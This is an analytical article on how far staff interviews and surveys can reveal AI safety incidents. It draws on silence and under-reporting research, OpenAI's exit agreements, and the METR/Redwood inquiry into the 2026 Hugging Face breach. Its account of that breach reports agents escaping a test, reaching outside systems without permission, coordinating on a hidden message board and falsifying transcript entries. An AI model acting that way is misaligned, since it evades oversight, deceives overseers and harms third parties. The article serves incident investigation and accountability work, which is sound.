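# Reliability of Employee Interviews and Surveys for Uncovering AI Safety Incidents

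## What staff are asked about AI safety incidents, and why they may hold back

Investigators use employee interviews and staff surveys to find out what happened when something goes wrong at a company that develops AI. They can learn much of this from logs, messages and written policies, but only employees know the rest. These employees earn a salary from the company under investigation, often own a small share of it, and mostly hope to keep working there or at a competitor. So they have reasons to leave things out, and whoever questions them has to judge what is missing.

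### Incidents, near misses and the two kinds of inquiry

An *AI safety incident* is an event in which an AI system, or the people and controls around it, caused harm or nearly did. A breach of the company's own safety rules also counts, even if it had no consequences. An event that nearly caused harm is called a *near miss*. For example, an AI system might obtain a password it should never have seen but happen not to use it.

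Official usage is narrower. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD (an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies), reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal duties, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It classes near misses as "AI hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to such harm. This distinction is sensible for comparing countries but works badly in an interview, because an engineer who watched a near miss can truthfully answer "no" when an interviewer using the OECD's definition asks about incidents. Outsiders also most need staff to speak up about near misses, since there is no injured party to complain.

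An *incident review* is an inquiry into an event the company already knows about. It sets out what happened, why, and who knew what and when, and usually involves long conversations with a few people. An *internal safety survey* is a questionnaire to a company's staff about incidents they have seen, or about how the company treats safety concerns. It gathers less detail than a review, but it reaches people no reviewer would have thought to interview and can turn up events nobody reported.

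### Who asks the questions

After an incident, the first person to question an employee tends to be a manager, who may also decide that employee's next promotion. Company lawyers may ask questions later. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined how outsiders could check whether an AI company follows its own safety rules. They note that when a law firm conducts such a review, attorney-client privilege can in many jurisdictions protect what people told the lawyers and what the lawyers concluded from disclosure. This may make a company more willing to let its staff talk, but it may also prevent anyone outside from reading their answers.

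Accounting firms, security auditors and specialist AI evaluators could also question staff. In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed that independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the most serious incidents. It wanted these researchers to be able to interview staff, among other kinds of access, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

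Public authorities also seek information about incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires certain developers of the most capable AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). State attorneys general can demand documents. One engineer may therefore describe the same incident to a boss, a lawyer, an evaluator and a government office, with something different at stake each time.

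### What only staff can supply

In one case from the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of an internal test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and into the servers of Hugging Face, another software company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights two passages from the technical report OpenAI later published. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. About a month earlier, a team at OpenAI had watched an agent use that message board.

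Records can show when such an alert occurred and what decision followed, but they are much less likely to explain the decision. To understand it, an investigator has to ask staff whether the people on call knew what the other team had seen, whether anyone argued for stopping, and what they thought the downsides of stopping would be.

Important facts about an incident can leave little or no written record, as two hypothetical examples show. In the first, a junior researcher tells a senior colleague over lunch that a safeguard looks broken, and the colleague says it always looks like that. There is no ticket or message, so only those two people can report the warning. In the second, a company's written policy lets any engineer halt a test, but everyone on the team understands that in the week before a launch they should check with the boss first. A reviewer who saw only the policy would conclude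 that the engineers were free to halt a test without asking.

### What they stand to lose

Pay can give staff a reason to hold back. At many AI companies, a good part of pay comes as equity, a stake in the company that *vests*, or becomes the employee's own, only after a set period of work. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI developer Anthropic in September 2026 over fears about where the technology was heading, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that employees there had to stay six months for their stock to vest. Coxon left after four. A colleague with the same worries and start date would have had a financial reason to keep quiet until November. The conflict continues after vesting, because the value of the stake still depends on how well the company does.

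Employees may also worry about confidentiality agreements, often without knowing whether talking to an outside reviewer would breach them. Staff on employer-sponsored visas can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs. The job market at frontier AI companies is also small, and moves between them, like Coxon's from OpenAI to Anthropic, are common enough that prospective employers could hear about someone's reputation for talking to investigators.

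Staff may also hold back out of loyalty, even if they are not afraid. An honest account may put the blame on a friend who made a defensible decision while on call at two in the morning. Many employees believe in the company's mission and expect that a scandal would let a less careful rival take the lead. Colleagues also share the rewards of a release, so an incident report that delays it hurts all of them.

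None of this makes silence certain. Belief in the mission can push the other way, particularly in people who took the job because AI worried them, and Coxon walked away from the equity. (Coxon also said that Anthropic had not, as far as Coxon had seen, compromised safety to outlast its competitors. A person who has given up money to speak freely need not have an incident to disclose.)

### Reticence, deflection and scripted answers

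Suppose that on the night of an alert, an engineer heard a colleague argue for stopping a test, but the test continued. A reviewer now asks the engineer, "Did anyone want to stop it?"

*Reticence* is leaving out something one knows, or declining to answer. The engineer might reply, "We looked at the alert, talked it over and kept the run going," which is true but doesn't mention the colleague. A yes-or-no questionnaire leaves less room for partial answers like this, so reticent staff either answer "no" falsely or leave the question blank.

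*Deflection* is answering a different question from the one asked. An employee asked whether anyone wanted to stop a test might reply, "The on-call lead can halt any evaluation, that's in the policy, but infrastructure would know more about it than I do." The reviewer learns who could have stopped the test, but the question remains unanswered.

A *scripted answer* is one that the employee, colleagues, managers or lawyers prepared or agreed beforehand. For example, an engineer might say, "The team assessed the alert under our established procedures and found no basis for interrupting the evaluation," after their manager sent round that sentence the day before. A scripted answer can be true, and preparation such as rereading one's own messages before an interview will probably improve an employee's account. But when five people repeat an agreed wording, their answers may be worth no more as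 evidence than one person's, even though they appear to corroborate each other.

An engineer who says, "I don't remember anyone wanting to stop it," may be holding back. The engineer could equally have forgotten a two-minute conversation from months ago, on a night when nothing seemed to go wrong, or may have been on another call and never known about it. The reviewer can't tell which from the answer alone, and each case needs a different approach. A promise of protection might get a frightened engineer to talk, but it won't help one who has forgotten. Seeing a timestamped message might bring the memory back. If the engineer never knew, the reviewer has to find somebody who did.

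The *disclosure rate* is the share of people who report an incident among those who know of it and are asked about it. Including people who never knew of the incident would make even a fully candid workforce look secretive.

### Homewood and colleagues on self-censorship

The most direct discussion of staff holding back at AI companies is a short passage in Homewood and colleagues' study of outside reviews. They define "self-censorship" as employees voluntarily withholding or altering what they tell reviewers, and they sort its causes into psychological, organisational and legal ones.

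Staff may hold back for psychological reasons, including fear of retaliation from peers as well as management, and the belief that speaking up will change nothing. That belief is easy to overlook because it can form without any threat, after a few earlier warnings led to no action.

One organisational reason employees may hold back is that they want to keep a high income. A workplace may also develop a "code of silence", which employees can agree on openly or just pick up. The authors cite an earlier study in which employees sometimes acted dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward, and suggest that a model's deployment or a rise in the company's market value could be such a reward.

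The legal reasons for holding back are more specific to this setting. Several US legal authorities may apply to the leading AI companies, from export controls to the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers. If a review finds that the company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly, that knowledge may help to establish negligence in a later lawsuit. This is a particular problem for incident reviews because they exist to establish who knew what and when, which is also the information that could cost the company most in court. Employees under confidentiality agreements may also fear breaching their contracts.

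Very little of this rests on evidence from AI companies. For retaliation, futility and financial incentives, the paper draws analogies from 2020 and 2021 research into auditing and workplace reporting in other fields. The group-dishonesty finding applies to a model launch only if staff experience the launch as a shared reward, which is likely but which the paper does not test. The legal part combines work on which American powers reach AI companies with a reasonable guess about what would worry an employee. The paper also cites contrary evidence that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management. The passage is best read as a list of plausible causes, since it does not estimate how much each one matters. Most measurements of how often people stay silent come from older industries.

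### The exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

One well-documented case at an AI company involves former employees. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreement OpenAI gave departing staff. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as writing that it barred them for life from criticising the company, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it. Staff who refused to sign risked losing equity that had already vested. Some had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo.

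Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling it, but said he had not known about it. Gizmodo noted that this was hard to reconcile with documents obtained by Vox, some of which reportedly bore Altman's signature. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on May 23 the company wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. According to Quartz, the exception was for agreements in which that promise was mutual.

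Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, people were under it when they decided whether to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign with roughly $2 million in equity at stake, by TIME's estimate. The secrecy clause would have been a particular problem for an investigator, because a former employee who could not admit to being under such an agreement would look the same as one who had nothing to report.

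On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to support open criticism by staff, and not to retaliate against anyone who goes public after other routes have failed. They also asked for a "verifiably anonymous" way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

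Of the thirteen signatories, seven gave their names and six signed anonymously. All four who then worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while five of the seven who had left OpenAI gave theirs. Only one person, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed by name while still working at one of the companies. Thirteen volunteers are not enough to estimate a rate, but the split is what one would expect if a current job discourages people from giving their names more than a past one does.

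NBC Washington's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's ‘serious risks'* reported that OpenAI, in its reply, said it agreed rigorous debate was crucial. The company pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, led by board members and company leaders. Both were part of the company, whereas the signatories had asked for anonymity that staff could verify and for someone outside the company to receive reports.

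Under SB 53, employees in California can go to the authorities when they believe that a developer has failed to report a critical safety incident, or that a large developer is not complying with its own published safety framework. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the whistleblowing provisions only a partial success. The law explicitly protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, but an engineer from another team who saw one is less clearly protected. Staff also have new reasons for caution. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed called the stated grounds a pretext, which the company denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

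## How much employees withhold

Researchers can measure a disclosure rate only if they already know what happened. They seldom do, so most published figures on employee silence measure something easier, such as how many people have ever kept a concern from their boss, or how many accidents employees described to a researcher but not to their employer. The best of this work comes from universities, hospitals and mines.

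### Admissions checked against known facts

Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, came close to measuring a disclosure rate directly. They gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates and had independent evidence about cheating for 79 of them. Some students were promised confidentiality, meaning the researchers would know who gave each answer but would not pass it on. Others were promised anonymity, meaning nobody, including the researchers, could tell who gave an answer. Among students who had cheated, 25% of those promised confidentiality admitted it, compared with 74% of those promised anonymity. Describing a behaviour as common rather than rare made no difference, so an interviewer who opens with "every team has these problems" may not gain much by it.

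A reviewer who interviews staff face to face can offer confidentiality at best. If AI staff behaved like these students, three in four of those with something to admit would keep it from the reviewer, so repeated denials would be weak evidence that nothing happened. But the students were being asked to confess their own misconduct, whereas an engineer who saw someone else dismiss an alert would be reporting a colleague, which could be easier or, out of loyalty, harder. The study was also small, with at most 79 cheaters across two conditions, so either percentage could be off by ten or fifteen points, although chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

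Removing the interviewer also helps, but less. *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann, 2012) cites a 2008 study by Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau that counted false denials about grades. Among people with a poor grade average, 83% denied it to a telephone interviewer and 62% denied it online. For a single unsatisfactory grade, the shares were 33% and 20%. Moving the survey online cut false denials by 13 to 21 points, but the rates for the two questions differed by more than 40 points in both formats, so a denial rate from one question can't be applied to another.

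Anonymity can also make answers worse. The British Psychological Society describes experiments by Lelkes and colleagues in which students ate sweets while filling in questionnaires and then reported how many they had eaten. Those who answered anonymously were less accurate. The students had little to hide, so anonymity may simply have removed a reason to take care. An anonymous survey could similarly bring in more mentions of an incident, but with vaguer dates and details.

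### Accidents that workers did not report

Probst and Graso (2013), in *Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?*, surveyed 212 copper miners in the southwestern United States. The average miner had experienced 2.84 accidents and reported 0.49, or about one in six. Both numbers are self-reported, so the real gap could be wider if some miners also hid accidents from the researchers.

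Miners who felt strong pressure to produce had more accidents and reported fewer of them to the company. If the same is true at AI companies, the weeks before a launch will bring more incidents but fewer reports, and anyone who looks only at the reports will think things are going well.

Supervisors matter as well. Probst and Estrada (2010) tested whether under-reporting depends on how supervisors enforce safety practices and on a company's *safety climate*, roughly the staff's shared sense of how seriously the company takes safety. In *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement*, Probst (2015) studied 1,238 employees in 33 organisations and found that supervisors' enforcement predicted how much went unreported.

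Official registers can miss most workplace injuries. Amy Zadow and colleagues at the University of South Australia linked confidential surveys of hospital employees to the injury register. The register held about 4% as many injuries as the employees described, according to Medical Xpress' *Unreported data for workplace injuries* (2017).

Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 American studies. The share of workers who did not report an injury or illness, either to management or to workers' compensation (the insurance for injuries at work), ran from 20% to 91%. Five of the studies give an idea of why the range is so wide:

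| Workers | Injury or illness | Not reported to | Share not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing home workers | Low back pain, past 3 months | Workers' compensation | 91% |
| Las Vegas hotel room cleaners | Work-related pain, past 12 months | Management | 67% |
| Surgeons in training (699 people) | Needlestick, past 5 years | Management | 51% |
| Surgical residents (7,395 people) | Needlestick, past 6 months | Management | 29% |
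| Carpenter apprentices | Any injury or illness, ever | Management | 20% |

Estimates of nonreporting differ even for needlesticks among trainee surgeons, with one survey finding 51% and another 29%. The two surveys covered different periods and recruited respondents differently.

Severity greatly affects how much employees withhold. In one of the reviewed studies, 74% of Michigan workers with a diagnosed repetitive-strain condition did not claim compensation, but this fell to 25% among those who had missed more than seven days of work in a row. This gives some reason to expect that AI staff would be more forthcoming about serious incidents than about near misses. I would not rely on it heavily, though, because a worker who is off sick needs the money, while an engineer who reports a serious incident gains nothing comparable and may have more to lose.

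Besides fear, workers said they did not report because it took too much time, they did not know how, or the injury was minor or just part of the job. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* found that 41.6% of the nurses could describe their institution's reporting procedure only vaguely, and that poor knowledge of the procedure was associated with more under-reporting. An AI engineer who sees agents try to get out of their test environment every week may likewise come to see these attempts as part of the job and stop thinking of them as incidents.

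### Concerns that employees kept from their bosses

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, which covered silence about problems of any kind, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, financial services, advertising and other industries, and promised them confidentiality. Thirty-four of them (85%) said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought was important with their bosses. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

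Employees most often mentioned keeping quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%). Incident reviews cover both topics. When explaining their silence, 30% said they feared being labelled a "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5% feared damaging their working relationships, 25% thought speaking up would achieve nothing, and 22.5% feared retaliation such as losing a job or a promotion. A law against retaliation would do little for people who mainly worry about being disliked by their colleagues.

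The researchers recruited from part-time MBA classes, offered a raffle for a restaurant gift certificate, and told students what the study was about, so people with a story to tell may have been more likely to volunteer. A bigger problem for estimating how much employees withhold is that the 85% includes anyone who stayed silent at least once. Suppose an employee has eight concerns over a few years and stays quiet about each with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance of at least one silence is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so a workforce that raises four out of five concerns can produce a figure close to 85%.

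In the nurses' study, 59.2% of the nurses who had been in contact with patients' blood or body fluids had left at least one exposure unreported, while 49.9% of all 747 exposures went unreported. The gap between the per-person and per-exposure figures would be larger in a group whose members had more exposures each.

Milliken and colleagues also found that employees who keep quiet with their boss often still talk to others. Of the 34 people who had held back, 26 said that coworkers knew about the issue and were uncomfortable raising it too. All 34 told the interviewers, who were outsiders with no say over their careers.

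### Why a high count can be a good sign

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson joined Harvard researchers measuring how often hospital staff made medication errors. Nurse investigators visited the wards at least daily to ask staff about errors, and searched patients' records for signs of them. Edmondson assessed how well the nursing teams worked and related this to their error rates.

*Learning from Mistakes is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reported that the better-performing teams at two hospitals had higher recorded error rates, though one might expect them to make fewer errors. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes the eight units compared. In the punitive units, nurse managers tended to wear business suits, and a nurse who had made a mistake recalled being "made to feel like a two-year-old". In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs and discussed their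 own mistakes with staff. Edmondson called the atmosphere there *psychological safety*, meaning that people felt able to admit an error without being humiliated for it.

Edmondson's abstract reports that the units differed both in how often errors happened and in how likely the group was to detect and learn from them. This is more careful than the common summary of the study, that the better teams made no more mistakes and were only more willing to discuss them. Eight units are too few to say how much each difference contributed to the number of recorded errors. But the study does show that using recorded errors to rank those units by safety could have sent inspectors to the wrong wards.

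If staff know of *N* incidents and report a share *d* of them, the count is *N* × *d*. Two workplaces' counts are a fair comparison of *N* only if *d* is the same in both, and often it isn't. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a survey at a Korean semiconductor company, cites work by Probst and colleagues in which organisations with a poor safety climate left 81% of eligible injuries unreported, against 47% where the climate was good. At those rates, if two companies had 100 injuries each, the one with the poor climate would report 19 and the one with the good climate 53, so the company with the good climate would look nearly three times as dangerous. The company with the poor climate could have twice as many injuries and still report fewer.

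The same goes for AI companies, and for one company over time. Reports of AI safety incidents may double after a company introduces an anonymous channel even if its systems are no less safe than before, and they may fall after it dismisses some outspoken researchers because the remaining employees are afraid to report. Edmondson found the differences between wards of the same hospital, in groups of typically four to twenty people, so a company-wide average can hide one frightened team, which may be the team that runs the riskiest tests.

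It follows that rewarding a low count is a bad idea. Many industrial companies have done this, with schemes that pay supervisors and employees when injury rates fall. *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (1999), whose authors were especially interested in such schemes, examined three industrial facilities. Fewer than 5% of workers had officially reported an injury or illness, while more than 85% had work-related symptoms. (Some of those symptoms were probably aches that few people would think of reporting, so the gap overstates how much the workers concealed.)

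### The claim that 82% of AI workers stayed silent

An October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency seems to show how common withholding is among AI staff. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting.

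The headline is about safety, but the question covered "safety, capability, or accuracy" concerns. An employee who let a manager exaggerate a chatbot's accuracy would count towards the 82%, as would one who said nothing about a broken safeguard. The question was also about meetings, so an employee who kept quiet in one but wrote to the safety team an hour later would count as silent, despite withholding nothing from the company.

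The 82% also depends on who answered. "AI worker" could mean a researcher who trains frontier models or a marketer at a start-up that resells another company's chatbot, and the marketer is unlikely to know of any serious incident. Recruitment matters as much. On a paid online panel, people can claim whatever job gets them into the survey, while an invitation shared by campaigners would mostly reach people who are already worried. Before using the figure from Movchan as an estimate for any company, readers need to know how many people answered, how they were recruited and how their jobs were checked.

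Mousicos reports that 72% of respondents would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capability. Worry may have spread that far by October 2026, or worried people may have been more likely to respond. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of nearly 4,000 AI researchers, most of whom were preoccupied with everyday problems in how people use AI rather than apocalyptic ones. That survey asked for opinions and wasn't limited to company staff, so it doesn't refute Movchan's, but it is a reason to check who was in Movchan's sample.

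Even if the 82% is accurate, it is no higher than the 85% that Milliken and colleagues found among employees in ordinary industries in 2003, so it is not evidence that AI companies are unusually secretive. If each employee had eight concerns and a 20% chance of staying silent about each one, 83% would stay silent at least once and 50% more than once, which is close to Movchan's 82% and 54%. But a workforce in which 82% had ever had a concern and none had ever voiced one would also produce the 82%. To distinguish these cases, a survey would have to ask how many concerns each person had and how many they raised.

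Surveys of people who use AI at work are easy to confuse with surveys of people who build it. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports research by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. The research found that 28% of employees had seen AI tools produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased outputs, and that three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour internally. These figures are useful for understanding offices, but they don't cover staff inside AI developers. The meaning of "employee" in such research also needs checking, because half of the 2,400 respondents to a Writer survey covered by Fortune (2026) were top executives.

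### Staff who spoke openly in autumn 2026

AI company employees spoke openly about AI risk in the autumn of 2026, which seems at odds with the idea that they are reticent. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, The Irish Times carried a New York Times report on the reaction. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele of OpenAI said AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote about being worried that AI would kill everyone. All three gave their names and still worked at the companies, as did Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI researcher whom Common Dreams quotes as saying that no single company or country could solve the problem.

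One explanation is that general opinions are safer to voice than facts about a particular incident. The reporting mostly fits this, since the named statements are opinions about AI, while the inside information came from unnamed sources. About a dozen employees described private chats and dinners to the New York Times, and two people recounted what Sam Altman had told an OpenAI staff meeting. In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources in reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests.

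But some of Mills' unnamed sources were giving opinions too. They said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives were out of touch. This suggests a slightly different distinction, between statements that could embarrass one's own employer and statements that couldn't. Unlike a general warning that AI may kill us all, a claim that one's boss will put profit first accuses someone in particular, and so does nearly any useful answer in an incident review. If so, Hubinger's or Kirsch's candour about extinction is weak evidence of how either would answer a reviewer's questions about a specific alert.

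General opinions had not always been safe to voice, either. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, told the New York Times that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist, and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". Inside Anthropic, one employee wrote of Coxon's comments, "It's what we've all been saying." As with Milliken's interviewees, colleagues already knew about the concerns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that Saturday calling for slower development, which may have made it easier to speak. The essay can't have prompted the first to speak, because Hubinger had already posted on the Tuesday.

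Reporters usually know who their unnamed sources are, so these employees were probably relying on confidentiality, not anonymity, and they still passed on things their companies had not published. An outsider's promise of confidentiality may therefore elicit more disclosure than the 25% in Ong and Weiss's experiment suggests. Press reports cannot show how much more, because they leave out the people who knew the same things and declined to talk.

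## Deciding what to ask people and what to take from records

An engineer asked in August what time an alert went off in June may well get it wrong, even with nothing to hide, while the log has the time to the second. Anyone planning an inquiry therefore has to decide early which questions to answer from records and which to ask people. Interviews are short, so it makes sense to use them for things only staff know.

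Records can answer many questions about the AI system itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) matches the possible causes of an incident to the records needed to test them: the agent's activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools it used. The table below adds questions about the people around the system.

| Question | Best source | How that source fails |
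|---|---|---|
| What did the AI system do? | Activity logs and transcripts | Parts may be missing, the company may hand over only a selection, and the system may have altered its own record |
| Who received an alert, and when? | Alert and paging records | They show that the alert arrived, not that anyone read or understood it |
| Who could have stopped the test? | Written policy, then the staff who work under it | Practice may differ from the policy, and staff may recite the policy anyway |
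| Why did nobody stop it? | The people on duty | They may fear blame, have forgotten, or mix in what they learned later |
| Had anyone seen this behaviour before? | Incident tickets and messages, then staff on other teams | Few people write down what seems routine, or think of it as an incident |
| Are the records complete? | The staff who collected them, then a check on a random sample | The staff may not know about the gaps, and a sample can miss rare events |

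It is easy to forget to ask whether a search covered all the records. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 test sessions for cases in which its Claude models had got into other companies' systems, and reported three. It later realised that it had missed a set of sessions, and found a fourth case there, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. An outsider who relied on the first search would have had the wrong count even if everyone at Anthropic had been candid. An easy way to look for such gaps is to ask the engineers who ran the tests where else sessions might be stored.

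### How METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI let in three outside investigators after its agents coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on August 26, describes in unusual detail how they worked and what limited them.

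On July 29 they agreed seven questions with OpenAI:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI had asked for the seventh. All of them are about the agents or the test rather than what OpenAI's employees knew or decided, so it was reasonable to rely mostly on records. By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used.

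They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They had asked for people who were themselves investigating the incident, and wanted their impressions of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, as well as an explanation of how OpenAI had assembled the datasets.

These conversations also produced leads beyond the seven questions. Several researchers said the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. One pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they took orders from each other. The investigators recorded both remarks, but looking into the training was out of scope.

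Wijk and colleagues describe many of the researchers as "forthcoming and collaborative". That is encouraging, but it was an easy test of candour, because explaining how a dataset was assembled is much less risky than explaining why one ignored an alert. The investigators do not report interviewing anyone who was on call in June about that decision, and such an employee would have had more to lose.

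### Data that arrived late

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that the company had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, all the message board entries.

On August 3, after leaving, the investigators proposed a much broader set of data. They also offered to continue without it if they could say plainly what was missing. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything. The investigators returned on August 5 and 6 and worked out that their transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI ran its own check and put the share at about 30%.

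OpenAI then invited the investigators back for August 15 and 16 and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the company had picked the transcripts with a simple search that the investigators could inspect. To test how complete the new set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the exact point in a transcript where an agent had written each one. They found it for 93 messages, and estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

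Their picture of the incident changed as a result. Greenblatt wrote on X that their understanding "shifted greatly" on the third visit, and that they decently understood several main parts of the story only on the last day of that visit. If they had published after the first two days, they could have answered every question honestly and still missed much of what had happened. A company can mislead an inquiry through its choice of records, even by accident and even when no employee holds anything back.

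The late data also affected the interviews. The investigators spoke to roughly eight of the nine researchers during the first visit, when they had seen only a small part of the evidence. They may have interviewed some of them again later, but they could not have asked in July about events they discovered in August. However, memories fade while investigators wait for complete records. A sensible compromise is probably to hold short interviews at once and agree at the outset that investigators can question the same people again.

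Even in the fuller records, more than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious cases but could not rule out better-hidden ones. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they analysed it using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Wijk as calling the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

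The investigators relied on OpenAI's statements for some points. The company attested that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical was missing between June 26 and July 6, a period from which the investigators saw one transcript.

### The warnings nobody was asked to explain

OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble well before July. The internal team that noticed an agent using a message board in late May had also seen agents reach the internet without permission, which Bloomberg reporters Metz and Stone date to May 26. On-call staff let the test continue after the June 27 alert. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) adds that an outage on the message board set off a security incident on July 5. The break-in at Hugging Face followed on July 11, and OpenAI took about another week to work out what had happened. By then Hugging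 Face had contacted the FBI, The Decoder reported.

OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios, but that doesn't explain why they didn't. Perhaps the team that saw the agents in May never told the people on call in June. Or the people on call may have known, but had seen so much odd behaviour from agents that one more case looked normal. Or they may have wanted to stop the test but doubted that they had the authority. Each explanation would need a different remedy: a better way to pass on warnings, a clearer rule about what counts as an incident, or explicit backing for anyone who halts a test. Messages between the teams might show whether anyone passed the warning on, but only the staff can say whether they felt free to act.

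The inquiry could not ask them because its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. It also excluded how far the security breach went, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. The June 27 alert fell within the inquiry's dates, June 26 to July 13, but outside its list of questions. The sighting in May fell outside both.

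OpenAI's 38-page report covered the whole two months, though in less depth. Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication, and checking its claims was also outside their scope. The public therefore has only the company's account of how its staff handled the warnings.

Senators have since sought more information. Josh Hawley sent Sam Altman 16 questions about the attack and OpenAI's response to it, IAPP reported. In a separate letter, published by Capitol Releases (2026), a senator asked whether OpenAI had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. The senator also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told TIME that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". This remark comes from one unnamed person and doesn't show how similar or serious those incidents were. But it bears directly on whether there was a wider pattern, which the investigators had agreed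 not to examine.

### Were the terms acceptable?

Critics object most to OpenAI's control of the investigation. Jackson and Ford credit the company for bringing in respected outsiders, but argue that a developer with so much at stake should not decide who investigates and what they see. In a story that appeared in The Indian Express, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and so is hardly hostile to the investigators, said the inquiry covered "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, much of which came after July 13, probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

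Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, was not persuaded that OpenAI's interest in protecting trade secrets justified the restrictions. Khlaaf noted that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. Fortune (2026) reported a similar comparison by Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if a manufacturer limited the investigation of a plane crash in this way.

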